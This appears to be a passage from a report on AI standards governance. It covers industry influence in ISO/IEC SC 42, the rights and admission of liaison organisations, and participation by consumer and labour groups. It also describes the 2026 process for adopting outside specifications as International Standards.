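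There is less evidence on SC 42 itself. People who had worked in both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that the international level was made up almost entirely of large technology companies. India's list does not fit that description, since it includes public institutes and government staff. The group's stronger evidence is a JTC 21 document listing the editors of seven ISO/IEC standards. Six of the editors were company representatives, including two from Microsoft and one from IBM.

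One of these standards, ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems, had an editor from Microsoft. The European Commission judged it unsuitable for the AI Act's requirement on quality management, partly because it covers risks to an organization, while the Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission's judgment supports the claim that SC 42's standards can suit companies better than regulators, but it is weak evidence that Microsoft caused the mismatch, because ISO expects its committees to use its general definition of risk and SC 42 wrote the standard before the EU adopted the Act.

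Defenders of the system reply first that companies have the technical knowledge. The Commission argued that conflict-of-interest rules like those for its own expert groups would exclude AI providers and deprive the work of expertise it needs. This is a good reason to include company engineers, but it does not explain why one company should have several of them or why the public should not know who employs them. An expert with long experience of AI standards described people from seven countries voicing similar opinions, and added, "In fact, you realise they all have the same line manager." Engineering knowledge also does not settle how much risk to the public is acceptable.

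National bodies vote on the text that experts write. These votes are a real check, but the same companies also sit in the mirror committees that decide them. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held more than half the seats in the British, French and Dutch AI committees. Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society. The votes also come late, when the working group has already settled most of the wording.

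Finally, committees must respond to comments. After an enquiry, the secretariat prepares a report with its observations on each comment, and the central office circulates it to the national bodies. A country with no expert in the working group can therefore still get an answer on the record. However, the answer may be a refusal, and the comments normally go to the group that wrote the text. If the chair then decides to proceed, only two or more P-members together can force a discussion at a meeting.

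## Liaison organizations: taking part without a vote

Trade unions, consumer groups, industry consortia and United Nations agencies can take part in JTC 1 and SC 42 as liaison organizations. They cannot be members because they do not represent a country. Liaison organizations see and comment on drafts, and in some cases help write them, but they have no vote.

### Categories A, B and C

Clause 1.17 of the ISO/IEC Directives sets out three categories.

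| | Category A | Category B | Category C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To contribute to a committee's work | To stay informed of a committee's work | To help draft standards in one working group |
| Who can apply | Non-profit legal entities with members worldwide or across a broad region | Intergovernmental organizations | Non-profit multinational organizations, which need not be legal entities |
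| Committee meetings | Takes part | Observes | Observes, if the committee invites it |
| Working groups | Appoints experts, who may be convenors or project leaders | No role | Full member of one group, but cannot lead it or a project |
| Proposing new standards | Yes | No | No |

All applicants need relevant expertise and a process for consulting the people they represent and reaching consensus among them. They must also accept the ISO and IEC rules on copyright and patents. Liaisons must be non-profit, so a single company cannot become one, but a consortium of companies can.

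Category A liaison is the closest to membership, but experts from liaison organizations do not count towards the five countries that must supply experts for a new project.

While category A experts act in a personal capacity, a category C representative must set aside every position except that of the organization.

Committees should treat comments from category A and B organizations the same way as comments from national bodies. This is a recommendation, because the clause uses "should" and not "shall". The clause does not mention category C organizations, which make their case inside the working group. Committees must seek the full backing of category A and B organizations for documents that interest those organizations, but they need not treat a refusal as sustained opposition.

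### How an organization gains admission

An organization applies separately to each committee it wants to work with.

1. It contacts the committee's officers and sends an application form to the central office of ISO or the IEC.
2. The central office checks that the applicant is eligible.
3. The central office consults the national body of the country where the applicant has its headquarters.
4. If that national body objects, the technical management board, which oversees the committees, decides the matter.
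5. The committee's P-members vote, and the applicant needs the support of two-thirds of those voting.

The third step gives the Belgian national body, but not those of other countries, a say on an application from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), because ETUC has its headquarters in Belgium. The Belgian body can delay the application but cannot block it alone.

Some ISO and IEC committees have rejected liaison applications from ETUC, ECOS (an environmental group) and Small Business Standards (which represents small firms), according to ECOS's *Mapping, analysis and recommendations for greater civil society inclusion in standardisation* (2025). The paper, written for a European Union forum, also reports long delays, which can make an applicant miss the period for commenting on a draft. The 2026 Directives still set no deadline for handling an application.

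ECOS asks European national bodies to vote for such applicants instead of abstaining. Abstentions do not count, so a few opponents can decide the result. Suppose ten P-members vote yes, six vote no and the rest abstain. The applicant fails because its 62.5% support is below the required two-thirds. If two of the abstaining countries had voted yes, it would have had 12 of 18 votes, exactly two-thirds, and would have been accepted.

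The committee reviews each liaison at least once a year, or at each plenary if it meets less often. Either side can end the arrangement if they cannot settle a disagreement about it.

### SC 42's liaison list

In November 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1 counted 19 category A and two category C organizations for SC 42. In June 2026, ISO listed 26 and three. Judging mostly by their names, the organizations on the 2026 list fall into these groups.

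| Kind of organization | Category A | Category C | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry and business | 9 | 1 | Cloud Security Alliance, MedTech Europe, MLCommons |
| Standards and technical bodies | 7 | 0 | ETSI, IEEE |
| Intergovernmental organizations and EU institutions | 6 | 1 | OECD, UNESCO, European Parliament |
| Civil society and other non-profits | 2 | 1 | Partnership on AI, European Center for Not-for-Profit Law |
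| Consumers | 1 | 0 | Consumers International |
| Labour | 1 | 0 | ETUC |

Some of these placements are debatable. For example, the Partnership on AI's members include technology companies as well as advocacy groups. Category B is empty because the intergovernmental organizations all have category A status, which gives them more rights.

Industry and standards bodies make up 17 of the 29 and most of the recent arrivals. Eight category A organizations were not on the list ISO published in May 2024. Seven are industry or standards bodies, and the eighth is the Blockchain & Climate Institute. Consumers International and ETUC were already on the ISO list in December 2020 and are still the only consumer and labour organizations.

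MLCommons, one of the newcomers, shows what a liaison can achieve. The consortium develops benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. According to MLCommons, two SC 42 standards on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119-2 and 42119-3, cite its benchmarks as examples. It is also contributing to a standard on what makes a good benchmark and to guidance on using ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. The citations bring the benchmarks to the attention of companies and auditors who follow the standards, though they don't oblige anyone to use the benchmarks.

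The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law has a much narrower role. Its only liaison with ISO is a category C place in SC 42's working group on foundational standards. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), that group prepared ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing the impact of AI systems, while the trustworthiness group was working on transparency and human oversight. Applicants had to complete a separate form for each working group, so the center would need to apply again to help write the transparency and oversight standards.

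### Consumer and labour groups

JTC 1 says it wants more consumers involved. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Consumer Engagement* (2025) argues that standards that address consumers' basic needs will be more relevant to the market and increase confidence in the resulting products. Consumer representatives make up less than 1% of the stakeholders recorded in ISO's technical bodies, according to an internal ISO assessment from 2024 that ECOS cites.

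In April 2024, ETUC's *STAND Newsletter* criticized a proposal for an ISO standard on AI in human resource management. The proposal was for ISO/TC 260, the human resource management committee, where ETUC has category A status, as it does in SC 42 (ISO, *European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)*). ETUC argued that the project would overlap with European work and could set lower requirements, because ISO/TC 260 does not have to follow the EU's AI Act (CEN-CENELEC, *Proposal for an ISO standard on AI in Human Resource Management*). It added that SC 42 was already developing many AI standards.

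ETUC has also contributed to two European standards for the AI Act, on risk management and quality management, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. JTC 21, the European AI committee, is developing both. ETUC has stronger rights there than in SC 42, since it can join European committees without applying and give a formal opinion on a draft. The changes consumer and labour groups have made to SC 42's own standards are harder to trace, partly because ISO restricts the working documents to people with an account.

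Cost is a large part of the problem. Companies can treat staff time spent on standards as an investment, as ECOS points out, but a non-profit has no product through which to recover the money. ANEC's *Ongoing and past projects* says that drafting takes a lot of time and that many groups have to hire an expert. ANEC, which represents European consumers in standards work, has relied on foundations to pay for its work on AI. The Mercator Foundation financed a project from 2022 to 2024, and the European AI & Society Fund then paid for a task force of nine consumer experts from eight countries.

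That money was mainly for work on JTC 21. SC 42 probably costs more to follow because its meetings have been as far apart as Berlin, Tokyo and Sydney, although members can attend some online. Even for JTC 21, most experts in a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, described prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation by civil society.

Equal treatment of comments would not remove every disadvantage. In a consultation reported by the Global Network Initiative, which works on human rights in the technology industry, one participant said that formal equality often hides differences in power and expertise. A dominant technology company can make a standard unworkable by refusing to implement it, but a consumer group has no comparable power.

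A group that wants to influence the vote can instead join a national mirror committee, if it meets the conditions for membership. ANEC recommends this route partly because it lets people work in their own language and contribute to both European and international standards. Consumers International could use both routes, commenting as a liaison while its national members argue for the same changes in their mirror committees.

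### Liaisons with other ISO and IEC committees

SC 42 also has internal liaisons, which connect it with other ISO and IEC committees. These are much easier to set up. Under clause 1.15 of the ISO/IEC Directives, one committee decides that it wants a liaison and the other must accept. The representative has no vote but can speak at the other committee's meetings and join its working groups, though only to present their own committee's views on matters within that committee's competence.

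In June 2026, 74 committees could read SC 42's documents, and SC 42 could read those of 54 committees, according to ISO's lists. The committees cover subjects from nuclear power stations and railways to dentistry and photography. Committees made up most of the "over 80 liaisons" that ISO/IEC JTC 1 reported for SC 42 in November 2024, and only 21 were outside organizations.

Internal liaisons help committees notice when their projects overlap, but they do not determine which committee should do the work. For example, SC 42 and ISO/TC 260 can read each other's documents, but neither can use the liaison to stop the other from starting a project on AI in recruitment. Committees use joint working groups for closer cooperation.

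### Submitting a finished specification

An outside organization may already have a specification that it wants countries to adopt as an International Standard. Until October 2026, it could submit the specification through the fast-track procedure, as Ecma did with Office Open XML, or, if JTC 1 had approved it as a submitter, as a "publicly available specification" (PAS). More than 115 standards came through the PAS route, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Industry*, and JTC 1 guaranteed that the standard would not diverge from the original specification without the owner's consent.

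A specification can enter the new adoption process (Annex F of the 2026 ISO/IEC Directives) in two ways. The committee's secretariat, a P-member or a category A liaison can propose a document from any source if its owner agrees. IEEE could therefore propose one of its own AI standards to SC 42. Alternatively, the owner can apply to become a "Recognized Submitter", which can submit documents itself within an agreed scope.

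A new applicant for that status goes through these steps.

1. The organization describes how it meets the criteria and which documents it plans to submit.
2. The P-members vote for eight weeks. With two-thirds support, the organization gains the status for two years, and the committee can later extend it by five years at a time.
3. The organization submits its first document within six months, with a report explaining how it meets the criteria. It can ask for six more months.
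4. The secretariat checks that the document belongs in the committee and does not conflict with an existing International Standard.
5. The P-members vote for four weeks on whether to begin the adoption. This again requires two-thirds support, and the chair then decides whether to proceed.
6. All national bodies vote on the document in a 12-week enquiry ballot, under the usual double test.

The chair and committee manager advise the organization throughout the process. The three ballots take 24 weeks in total, so a new applicant that started on 5 October 2026, when the rules took effect, could not finish before late March 2027. A proposal from a P-member or a category A liaison skips the first ballot.

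National bodies can accept or reject the document, but they have little power to amend it. Suppose a specification passes the enquiry ballot, but several countries ask for a clearer definition of "high risk". The chair works with the secretariat and consults the central office to decide whether the text needs an immediate change. If no immediate change is needed, the document goes straight to publication and the comments are kept for a future revision. If one is needed, the adoption ends, as it would after a failed ballot, and the text can continue only as an ordinary project.

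If the owner has ruled out changes in advance, countries must choose between the text as it stands and no standard, so a country that wants a correction has to decide whether the flaw is serious enough to justify a no vote. A Recognized Submitter can also withdraw its document at any time before publication.

After publication, the owner keeps the copyright in its original version and may continue to maintain the specification. But to add later changes to the International Standard, it has to repeat the adoption process, and countries vote again.
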